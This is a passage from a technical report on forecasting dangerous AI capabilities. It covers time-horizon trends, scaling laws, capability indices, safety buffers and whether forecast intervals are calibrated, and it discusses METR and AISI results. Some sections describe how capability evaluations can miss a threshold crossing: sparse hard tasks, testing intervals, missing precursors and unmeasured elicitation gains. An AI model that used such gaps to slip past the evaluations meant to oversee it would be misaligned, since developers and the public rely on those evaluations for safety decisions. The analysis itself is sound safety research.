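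The experts' estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. They also varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage than for probabilities of success, which can't go above 100%. The mapping from scores to harm is therefore least certain at high scores, where a forecaster most needs it to place a threshold for severe harm. AI-simulated experts gave lower and less uncertain estimates of total risk, and their estimates differed more from the human ones as tasks got harder. A forecaster who relied on them would expect a given amount of risk at a higher score, and so at a later date, with a narrower range of possible dates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

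Developers often test for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, so that they don't have to forecast the dangerous level itself. For example, the ability to break into a simple network might be a precursor to autonomous attacks on hardened ones. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), this approach assumes that an AI model can't acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, and that the gap between the two is large enough for evaluators to notice the precursor in time. It also assumes that evaluators track everything that improves AI models, including data, algorithms and computing power, and can turn these inputs into accurate forecasts.

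Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet justify these assumptions rigorously. Some sequences are predictable, since an AI model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers have no general method for predicting the order in which abilities appear or how far apart they will be. A single improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A developer could build confidence through a record of correct forecasts, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that there may be few generations of AI models before dangerous ones arrive.

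Their argument is a good reason not to treat the absence of a precursor as proof of safety, but it is weaker against a forecast that gives probabilities and allows for a short gap. The steady rise of the time horizon since 2019 also suggests that average ability on such tasks grows fairly gradually. Individual skills may not, and a model with a horizon of a few hours can still be unexpectedly good at one kind of attack.

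### Choosing a date to prepare for

A safety team that prepares for the median date has a 50% chance of being late. How much earlier it should be ready depends on the costs of the two mistakes. If every month of being ready too early costs $c_E$ and every month of being late costs $c_L$, the date with the lowest expected cost is the percentile

$$q=\frac{c_E}{c_E+c_L}$$

of the crossing date's distribution. At an earlier date, the expected saving from waiting another month exceeds the expected harm, and at a later date the reverse is true. If lateness is nine times as costly as earliness, $q$ is 10%. In the seven-model example, the 10th percentile for the line is between months 42 and 43, over five months before the median. A team that needs a year to build its safeguards would have to start around month 30.

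An early percentile can be useful even when the late end of the distribution is too uncertain to use. With seven releases in seven months, the 95% interval has no upper limit but still begins in month 34. Very early percentiles are less reliable. The 1st percentile in the original example is month 37, but that figure depends on errors following a bell curve even in the tails, and seven AI models are too few to confirm that they do.

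The early percentiles depend mostly on the fastest curve the forecaster takes seriously. On Moss's linear curve alone, the 10th percentile for a one-month horizon is about May 2028. Giving half the weight to the quadratic curve moves that date to about August 2027. A team preparing for an early date should therefore spend more effort deciding whether an accelerating trend is plausible than narrowing the interval around a linear one.

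### How often to test, and at what level

Evaluators can also use the pace of the trend to decide when a test result should trigger preparations. Suppose that the dangerous horizon is 64 hours and that safeguards take six months to build. Evaluators test every three months and need another month to analyse the results. In the worst case, an AI model passes the warning level just after a test, and ten months go by before the safeguards are ready. If $L$ is this total delay and $D$ the doubling time, the warning level has to be

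$$H_{\text{warn}}=H^*\,2^{-L/D}.$$

With a doubling time of 5 months, ten months is two doublings, so the warning level is 16 hours. The data in the example are also consistent with a doubling time of 3.8 months, which lowers the warning level to about 10 hours. Individual AI models differ from the trend, and one in twenty is more than about 0.8 doublings above it. Allowing for that lowers the warning level further, to about 6 hours.

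Testing monthly instead of every three months would shorten the delay from ten months to eight. The warning level for a 5-month doubling time would then rise from 16 hours to 21, which would make false alarms less likely without reducing the time to prepare. But more frequent testing can't make up for the time lost if safeguards take years to build.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that several developers' safety policies include or imply such a margin, called a safety buffer. A buffer fails if AI models cross it between two tests, which more frequent testing would make less likely. It also fails if a dangerous ability appears without the expected precursor, and then no testing schedule provides a warning.

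Frequent tests are of little use if they contain too few hard tasks. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe testing with a function $r(u)$, which measures how sensitive the tests are at danger level $u$. If an AI model has reached level $y$, above a threshold $y^*$, the chance that the tests fail to reveal the crossing is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right).$$

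Only sensitivity above the threshold counts in this formula. Bova and colleagues illustrate it on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and AI models that advance by one unit per period. Very sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take one and a half periods, and there is just under a 10% chance that they miss it altogether.

Bova and colleagues then assume that evaluators have almost no tests above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the sensitive tests and 40% for the others. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where testing drops off, both kinds of test miss it more than 80% of the time. But if evaluators use only the hardest tests, they lose track of AI models approaching the threshold and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near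 the current frontier and much harder ones. Their numbers are only illustrative, and their method rules out false alarms, but real evaluations have a similar drop in sensitivity. METR has so few tasks of 16 hours or longer that its tests could easily fail to show that an AI model had crossed a 64-hour threshold.

Testing only new releases can also miss a crossing, because an existing AI model can improve when someone finds a better way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in which GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded on 5% of one type, buffer overflows. With new software around it, the same AI model succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with several attempts. A trend that plots each AI model once, at its release date, cannot show this jump, so evaluators need to retest older AI models when methods for using them improve.

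## Forecasts from training compute and from several benchmarks together

AI models improve because developers train them with more computation and find better ways of using it, but a trend over time measures neither directly. Some forecasters therefore predict from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters can also replace a small test of a dangerous ability, such as Cybench's 39 challenges, with a general capability score from many benchmarks, which depends much less on a few tasks.

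Forecasting from training compute or from a combined benchmark score adds something else to estimate. Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier AI models, and the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no change to fiftyfold. By their central estimate, AI models would gain about 0.3 capability units a year even if training compute stopped growing, compared with an actual gain of 0.55. A forecaster who uses a general score also has to estimate the dangerous ability from it, which introduces further error.

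### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is an equation that predicts an AI model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 AI models and fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the AI model) and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The exponents determine the best use of a compute budget $C$: the ideal number of parameters grows in proportion to $C^a$, with $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Developers know the result as the Chinchilla law, after an AI model that DeepMind trained according to it.

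Hoffmann's team gave an interval for $a$ of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found this implausibly narrow for so few data points. They recovered 240 of the points from the positions and colours in a published chart, then refitted the equation to 4,000 redrawn datasets. The standard error of $a$ was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. Intervals shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required 2,500 times as many AI models, or about 600,000.

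| Quantity | 2022 fit | Refitted value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| $a$ | 0.454 | 0.5126 | 0.02 |

A lead author on the 2022 study later explained the cause. Fitting software improves its estimates step by step and stops when the gains become negligible. The team had averaged the errors over the data instead of adding them up, which made every gain look small, so the software stopped too early. It also stopped early in each bootstrap refit, close to its starting values, so the refits hardly differed. METR's bootstrap did not reveal the regularization mistake for a similar reason.

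The 2022 fit implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens of text per parameter. The refit implied about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original study and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original study's practical advice also holds under various changes to the analysis.

In the table, the standard error of $B$ is more than half of $B$, but the fitted curve is much more certain than that because $B$ and $\beta$ tend to rise together in such fits. For $10^{11}$ tokens, the term $B/D^\beta$ is 0.20, and raising $\beta$ by one standard error without changing $B$ would cut it to 0.12. Forecasters therefore need to take all the parameters from the same refit instead of drawing each one separately.

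A close fit to past data also gives little assurance about larger AI models. In four comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla equation explained at least 95% of the variation in the data, but its errors far outside the fitted range were three to seven times as large as those inside it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can change a study's conclusions. Many of the papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

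### Observational scaling laws

A safety team can't tell from an AI model's low loss whether it can break into a network, and few researchers can afford to train hundreds of models to find out how loss relates to that ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used existing models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. These models belong to different families, such as Llama-2, which includes models of several sizes, and some families get more capability than others from the same compute.

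Ruan and his co-authors assume that all families share the same few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they acquire them. Let $S_m$ be the list of capabilities of AI model $m$, $C_m$ its training compute, and $y_m$ its score on the task of interest. For a family $f$,

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \ln\frac{y_m}{1-y_m}\approx\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha.$$

The first equation has separate constants for each family, and the second applies to every AI model. The capabilities come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across AI models, then the next most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For 77 AI models from 21 families, the first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted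 for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 AI models with the least training compute and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included some on which earlier researchers had seen ability appear suddenly as AI models grew. The predictions were much better than those based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted equations in May 2024, and the equations later predicted well for 20 AI models collected by that September. There is less evidence that the method works for AI agents, because the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on another.

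These tests used the stronger AI models' actual benchmark scores to predict their scores on other tasks. They show that one ability can be inferred from others, but forecasting when an AI model with those scores will exist requires another equation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best when every AI model has taken every benchmark. Old benchmarks are too easy for new AI models, however, and developers rarely test old AI models on new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, only a fifth of the possible combinations. They put them all on one scale with

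$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is now the capability of AI model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores on it rise. An AI model with capability equal to a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. AI models that have taken two benchmarks reveal which one is harder, and chains of such links connect tests from different years. Least squares estimates all the values together. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes, so Ho's team fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark.

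The error bars on each AI model's capability show how far the estimate can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. They are useful for checking which estimates the data constrain tightly, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value. For the pace of frontier progress, data since 2023 give an estimate of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Including older AI models lowers the estimate to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The two intervals barely overlap, so neither covers the uncertainty about which years to use.

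They also looked for changes in the pace of progress. When they fitted a trend with one bend, the bend fell in April 2024, and progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But on simulated data with steady progress, the same method found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. So even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that progress had really accelerated by only $1/0.38$, or about 2.6.

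Epoch AI, where several of the study's authors work, publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks, and its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that has replaced least squares. The fit assumes that scores follow a beta distribution around the curve, and it estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. The published 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an AI model's plausible capabilities. Because the fit estimates capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly, the interval includes uncertainty about both.

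Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so these two AI models have no interval, and the intervals for the others describe positions relative to them. If GPT-5's results were partly luck, the scores of all the other models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet shift. To include such shared errors in a trend's uncertainty, a forecaster has to fit the trend line separately to each draw from the Bayesian fit, because the models' capabilities vary together from draw to draw.

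Epoch AI also has a version for hacking, the Cyber ECI. It adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contains almost none, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Forecasters can use it to identify AI models that are unusually good at hacking for their general ability, but not to measure how fast hacking ability is growing, because Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A line fitted to the Cyber ECI would therefore mostly reproduce the trend in general capability.

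### Correlated benchmarks and related AI models

The 41 benchmarks provide less information than 41 independent tests because an AI model can do better than its general capability predicts on several similar benchmarks at once. Scores also rise together because more capable models do better on most benchmarks, but that correlation is what makes a single index possible.

Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An earlier analysis of much the same data named its second principal component "Claudiness", for strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A Claude model's index score therefore depends on how many coding benchmarks the index includes.

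The published Bayesian fit treats an AI model's deviations on different benchmarks as independent, so its intervals are probably too narrow. If the deviations have an average correlation of 0.1, the formula for effective sample size makes 41 benchmarks equivalent to about 8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to fewer than 5. Ho's team notes the related flaw that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data.

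Related AI models cause the same problem when a forecaster translates general capability into a score on a particular test. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models, an average of 3.7 per family. If deviations within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 77 models provide as much information as 33 unrelated ones. A bootstrap should resample whole model families, just as it resamples whole task families when estimating a time horizon.

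Ruan's team also found that forecasts fitted to 12 well-chosen AI models were almost as accurate as forecasts fitted to all 47. They chose the 12 that should, in theory, let a regression predict the others with the smallest error. Forecasters can therefore test fewer models. But the other 35 added little accuracy, so an interval that treats all 47 as independent would be too narrow.

### The two-step forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues

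Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used general capability to forecast scores on particular benchmarks, and tested the approach on past data. They first fit a straight line to predict general capability from release date or training compute, then used a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to convert general capability into a benchmark score. They fit the line only to frontier AI models, since they wanted to predict these, but fit the sigmoid to all AI models.

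They tried two measures of general capability, the first principal component of benchmark scores (PC-1) and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two AI models' answers. Elo ratings can keep rising after AI models have mastered every benchmark, but they have meaning only relative to the other AI models in the ranking. Each of two possible inputs can be used to predict the score through PC-1, through Elo, or directly in one step, which makes six methods.

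For the backtest, they took 38 AI models with Elo ratings and scores on six benchmarks, and divided them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and finally the first three to predict the fourth. The table shows the root-mean-square error for frontier AI models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
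|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave more accurate forecasts than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. The ranking is uncertain. Each group contains few frontier AI models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be. Because the six errors are noisy, the method with the lowest one will also tend to have a higher error on new data.

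Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecasts because both are public for nearly all frontier AI models. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with simple software around them, and METR supplied results for eight on RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research tasks. They also made a "high-elicitation" forecast that included the best public results, from software built to get the most out of each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple software and 62% with the best, a gap about three times the typical error in the backtest.

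| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple software | High elicitation | Target | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates are for high elicitation, except those for RE-Bench. Human experts score 1 on RE-Bench. With simple software, the central dates for reaching 90% were January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 on Cybench. All the intervals extend further after the central date than before it, as intervals for crossing dates usually do.

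Later scores compared unevenly with the forecasts. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, somewhat below the high-elicitation forecast for January and far above the low-elicitation one. Progress on Cybench was faster than expected. GPT-5.5, which was available by mid-2026, passed 94% of its runs in the tests by Kassianik, Nelson and Singer. Mid-2026 is about half a year before the central date for 90% and close to the early end of the interval, although with so few challenges the model's true success rate could still be below 90%. Pimpale's team had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they had not accounted for AI models that improve their answers by computing for longer.

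### How error passes through both steps

A two-step forecast is wrong if the line gives the wrong capability or if the sigmoid converts the right capability into the wrong score. Write the sigmoid as $y=\sigma(u)$ with $u=ez+f$, where $z$ is the predicted capability. If the errors are independent, the variance of $u$ for a new AI model is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(u)\approx e^2s_z^2+s_{\text{curve}}^2+s_{\text{bench}}^2.$$

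Here $s_z$ is the standard error of the new AI model's capability, including its scatter around the line. $s_{\text{curve}}$ is the uncertainty of the sigmoid at that capability, and $s_{\text{bench}}$ is the scatter of individual AI models around the sigmoid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast score is 70%, the standard error of the Elo rating is 35 points, and $e$ is 0.02 per point. The first step then contributes $0.02\times35=0.7$ to the standard deviation of $u$. Let the curve contribute 0.4 and the scatter around it 0.3:

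| What the interval includes | Standard deviation of $u$ | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Second step only | 0.50 | 47% to 86% |
| Both steps | 0.86 | 30% to 93% |

A forecaster who treats the predicted Elo rating as known leaves out two thirds of the variance. Adding the first step's variance is only approximate when both steps use the same AI models, because an Elo rating that is too high by chance affects both the line and the sigmoid. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling the AI models and refitting both steps to each resample. It then has to add the scatter around the line and around the sigmoid.

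Noise in the Elo ratings also makes the fitted sigmoid too shallow, just as errors in human task times flatten METR's curve. The sigmoid's forecasts therefore put high scores too far in the future.

Ho and colleagues forecast time horizons by extending their capability trend to October 2028 and converting it to minutes with the formula $\exp(3.69\,C_m-4.58)$. They got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Both limits can be reproduced by starting from GPT-5's capability of 2.65, adding three years of progress at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year, and applying the formula. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the pace of progress but treats GPT-5's capability and the conversion as exact, although capability explained only 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The limits match only if a week has 168 hours, so the 17-week horizon is about 17 of METR's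 working months, which have 167 hours each.

Epoch AI's domain indices account for error in the first step, which estimates benchmark difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI takes a draw of these values from the general fit, resamples each AI model's benchmark results ten times with replacement, and re-estimates the model's capability each time. A thousand draws give 10,000 estimates, and the middle 90% form the interval. This resampling is weak when an AI model has few benchmark results. A model needs only two in a domain to get a score, and half of all resamples from two benchmarks contain the same one twice.

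### Sigmoids fitted to low scores

Tests of dangerous abilities are often so hard that most AI models fail nearly everything. Ho and colleagues found most Cybench results clustered at low scores, and thought that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few AI models had done well on them. Low scores leave the rest of the curve almost unknown. Take a sigmoid with ceiling $h$, slope $a$ and midpoint $m$, the date at which it reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint,

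$$\frac{h}{1+e^{-a(x-m)}}\approx h\,e^{-am}\,e^{ax}.$$

The data in this range can determine the growth rate $a$ and the product $he^{-am}$, but not $h$ and $m$ separately. A lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint fits equally well. The following three curves all start near 1% and at first double about every six months:

| Month | Ceiling 100%, midpoint month 40 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint month 34 | Ceiling 25%, midpoint month 28 |
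|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 18 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| 36 | 39% | 28% | 18% |
| 60 | 91% | 48% | 24% |

At month 18, the highest and lowest curves are 1.3 points apart. With one run on each of 100 independent tasks, a score near 7% has a standard error of 2.6 points, which is too large to tell those two curves apart. Three and a half years later, one curve is almost four times as high as another.

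Forecasters usually deal with this by assuming a ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues set it to 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and to 1.67 for RE-Bench, based on estimates of the best achievable performance. Ruan and colleagues restricted it to between 80% and 100%. With this restriction and data from dozens of AI models, they could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would start to rise. Assuming a ceiling is reasonable when every task in a test has a correct solution, but a bootstrap that keeps the ceiling fixed does not account for uncertainty about it.

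The shape of the curve near 100% is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line predicted missing scores about as well. The line can reach 100% at a finite level of capability, while the sigmoid only approaches it, so the two give different dates for a threshold of 90% or more.

Faulty tasks can also put the real ceiling below 100%. Suppose that Elo ratings rise by 100 points a year and $e$ is 0.02, as in the earlier example. If the midpoint and slope stay the same, the curve reaches 90% about four months later with a ceiling of 95% than with a ceiling of 100%, and it never reaches 90% if the ceiling is 90%.

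## Whether the intervals contain the truth as often as they claim

Intervals in forecasts of AI capabilities are harder to check than those in weather forecasts, which can be compared with the outcome daily. AI forecasters have published few intervals, many of the outcomes are still years away, and the forecasts that can already be checked mostly concern the same few AI models.

### Measures of calibration

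The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the intervals. *QuantSightBench* (2026) had AI models forecast quantities with 90% intervals. The intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1% of the outcomes, so they were too narrow.

The probability integral transform distinguishes a near miss from a large one and shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, which a count doesn't. It is the share of the predictive distribution at or below the outcome $y$, written $F(y)$. In December 2025, traders on *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave a 15% chance that METR's longest 50% horizon for AI models released by August 2026 would be 16 hours or more. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview therefore has a value of 0.85 or higher. Over many calibrated forecasts, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch at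 both ends, the intervals are too narrow, and if they bunch only near 1, the forecasts are too low.

A forecaster can cover every outcome with intervals from one minute to a thousand years, so a good score has to penalize width too. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ with stated coverage $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,0),$$

and lower is better. Take an 80% interval from 4 to 16 hours, which is two doublings wide. If the horizon turns out to be 32 hours, one doubling above the upper limit, the score is $2+10=12$. An interval from 2 to 64 hours would have scored 5.

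The continuous ranked probability score does the same for a whole predictive distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}$ is 0 below the outcome and 1 at or above it, so the score measures how far the forecast was from putting all its probability on the actual outcome. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling scores 0.23 if its centre is right and 1.45 if its centre is two doublings off. With a standard deviation of two doublings, the scores are 0.47 and 1.20. Calculating both scores in doublings instead of hours keeps the longest horizons from dominating the average.

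### Tests on simulated and past data

An analyst can invent AI models with a known doubling time, simulate their test results, run the whole forecasting method, and count how often its intervals contain the known answer. Bowyer and colleagues ran this kind of test on intervals for success rates. Simulation reveals errors in the method, such as too few redrawn families, but only under the conditions the analyst builds in.

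A test of coverage should include a change of pace. The earlier example of a trend had seven AI models and a doubling time of 5 months. If the doubling time drops to 3 months just after the last release, the 95% prediction interval for a new AI model covers the outcome about 62% of the time one year ahead and 28% two years ahead, even though the calculation is correct. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) found a similar pattern in monthly data from four regions during a structural break. Coverage for a statistical model that did not adjust to the break was 54% one month ahead and 44% six months ahead, though the 44% comes from only eight forecasts. The better calibrated of two versions that allowed for the break had coverage of 80% and 75% at the same horizons.

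A backtest uses real data. The analyst picks a past date, hides all later data, fits the trend, and issues an interval for, say, one year ahead. The analyst then checks whether the interval contained the actual result, moves the date forward, and repeats. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) refits its statistical models at every forecast date and tracks coverage over windows of 100 forecasts, which shows whether the intervals stay too narrow for long periods.

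No capability trend is long enough to test whether forecast intervals contain the truth at their stated rate. METR's series has only three AI models from before 2023, so the trend could not be usefully fitted until about 2024. That leaves roughly two one-year forecasts that don't overlap. Forecasts for shorter periods are more numerous but are less informative about the distant dates that matter for planning. Some test periods in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues lasted only two months.

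Hindsight is also hard to remove, because METR chose its current tasks after seeing how earlier AI models performed, and an analyst in 2026 already knows that an exponential curve fitted well. Kwa and colleagues worked backwards, fitting a trend to AI models from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, and checking whether it agreed with the trend since 2019. It did, although growth was about 20% faster in the later period. This supports a steady trend over those years but does not test the coverage of any interval.

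Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will exceed various levels of training compute, and tested their intervals on 2020 to 2023. Their 90% intervals contained all 24 past counts, which they considered strong evidence that the intervals for 2025 to 2028 would also hold. But the test shows only that the method can reproduce the period it was built on, since they had based several of its settings on the range of values seen in those same years, often only six data points. Four of the 24 counts were also zeros with an interval from zero to zero, and many of the others overlap, since an AI model above one level is also above every lower one.

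### What ten forecasts can show

Suppose someone issues ten independent 80% intervals, and an auditor calls them too narrow if five or fewer contain the outcome. Calibrated intervals would fail this test 3% of the time. Intervals that really cover only 50% of outcomes would fail 62% of the time, so the auditor would miss even this severe overconfidence in more than a third of cases. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that intervals cover 70% of outcomes instead of 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need roughly 110 independent forecasts.

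Forecasts from one trend are not independent. In the seven-model example, the fitted line contributes about three quarters of the variance of a forecast two years ahead, and every forecast from that line shares its error. Ten AI models released around that date therefore have forecast errors with a correlation of about 0.75. Their hits and misses have a correlation of about 0.4, so the formula for effective sample size makes the ten forecasts worth little more than two. The auditor's test becomes much weaker:

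| Ten 80% intervals | Chance of failing if calibrated | Chance of failing if true coverage is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3% | 62% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.75 | 17% | 50% |

A failed test raises the odds that the intervals contain the truth 50% of the time rather than 80% by a factor of 19 if the forecast errors are independent, but by a factor of only 3 if they are correlated. A passed test is also less reassuring when errors are correlated, because a single trend line that happens to be right can produce all ten hits.

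### How METR's trend fared

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, and the best AI model in their data was o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. Continuing from o3 at that pace gives forecasts for the record-setters that followed. METR's revised task set raised o3's own horizon to 121 minutes, so the fairest comparison starts there:

| AI model | Forecast from 110 minutes | Forecast from 121 minutes | Measured on revised tasks (95% interval) |
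|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 4.2 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.9 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6.0 hours | 6.6 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

All four AI models exceeded the forecast. The first two were close to it, and METR's later correction of its regularization mistake would bring them closer. Claude Mythos Preview was at least 1.3 doublings above the forecast. Starting from o3 makes the long-run trend look more accurate than it was, because o3 was above the fitted line. That line reached one month of work in mid-2029, which implies a horizon of only about 3 hours in April 2026.

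If the forecast starts from 110 minutes, the published interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 5.1 to 8.1 hours. But that interval covers uncertainty in the slope of the trend, and nobody published a prediction interval for individual AI models that could be checked against the measurement. If individual models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, a rough 95% prediction interval would have ended near 13 hours. A horizon of 16 hours is outside that interval, but the lower limit of METR's measurement, 8.5 hours, is inside it.

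The choice of years made the largest difference. Extending the 2024–2025 trend from o3, with a doubling time of about 106 days, gives about 19 hours for April 2026, which is consistent with the measurement. However, Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that trend. Their forecast of one-month tasks cannot be scored yet.

METR's change of tasks also provides a small test of its intervals for single AI models. METR lists estimates from both task sets for seven models, and six of the seven new estimates fall inside the old 95% intervals. This is about what one would expect, because the second estimate has its own error, and a 95% interval around the first contains an equally noisy second estimate only 83% of the time. The two task sets overlap, which should raise that share, but some of the new tasks probably differ in difficulty, which should lower it. All seven models attempted the same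 tasks, so the seven comparisons amount to one or two independent checks.

### How AISI's trend fared

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon on its hacking tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate implied. AISI does not know whether their results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had described its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

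AISI published no interval for either doubling time, so we can't check whether its intervals contained the truth. But for a 95% interval around the earlier estimate of 8 months to include the revised estimate of 4.7, it would have had to run from about 4.7 to 13.6 months, assuming it extended equally far in both directions on a logarithmic scale. The February estimate looked more stable because leaving out any one AI model changed it little, but the next two AI models still exceeded the trend. Leaving out old data points can show whether one of them determines the slope, but not whether later models will follow it.

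The same AI model can be far from one trend and close to another. Claude Mythos Preview was well above the trend on AISI's hacking tasks, but not far above the recent trend on software tasks. When AISI fitted METR's 80% horizons on software tasks for AI models since late 2024, the doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

These misses are good evidence that progress in 2025 and early 2026 was faster than the longer trends implied, but much weaker evidence about how often such intervals will contain the truth. Even calibrated 80% intervals miss one time in five, and a single surprising release can cause several misses. METR's and AISI's largest misses both involve Claude Mythos Preview, so they are not fully independent. The near-perfect scores on both task sets also make it hard to tell how large the misses were.

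### Expert forecasts

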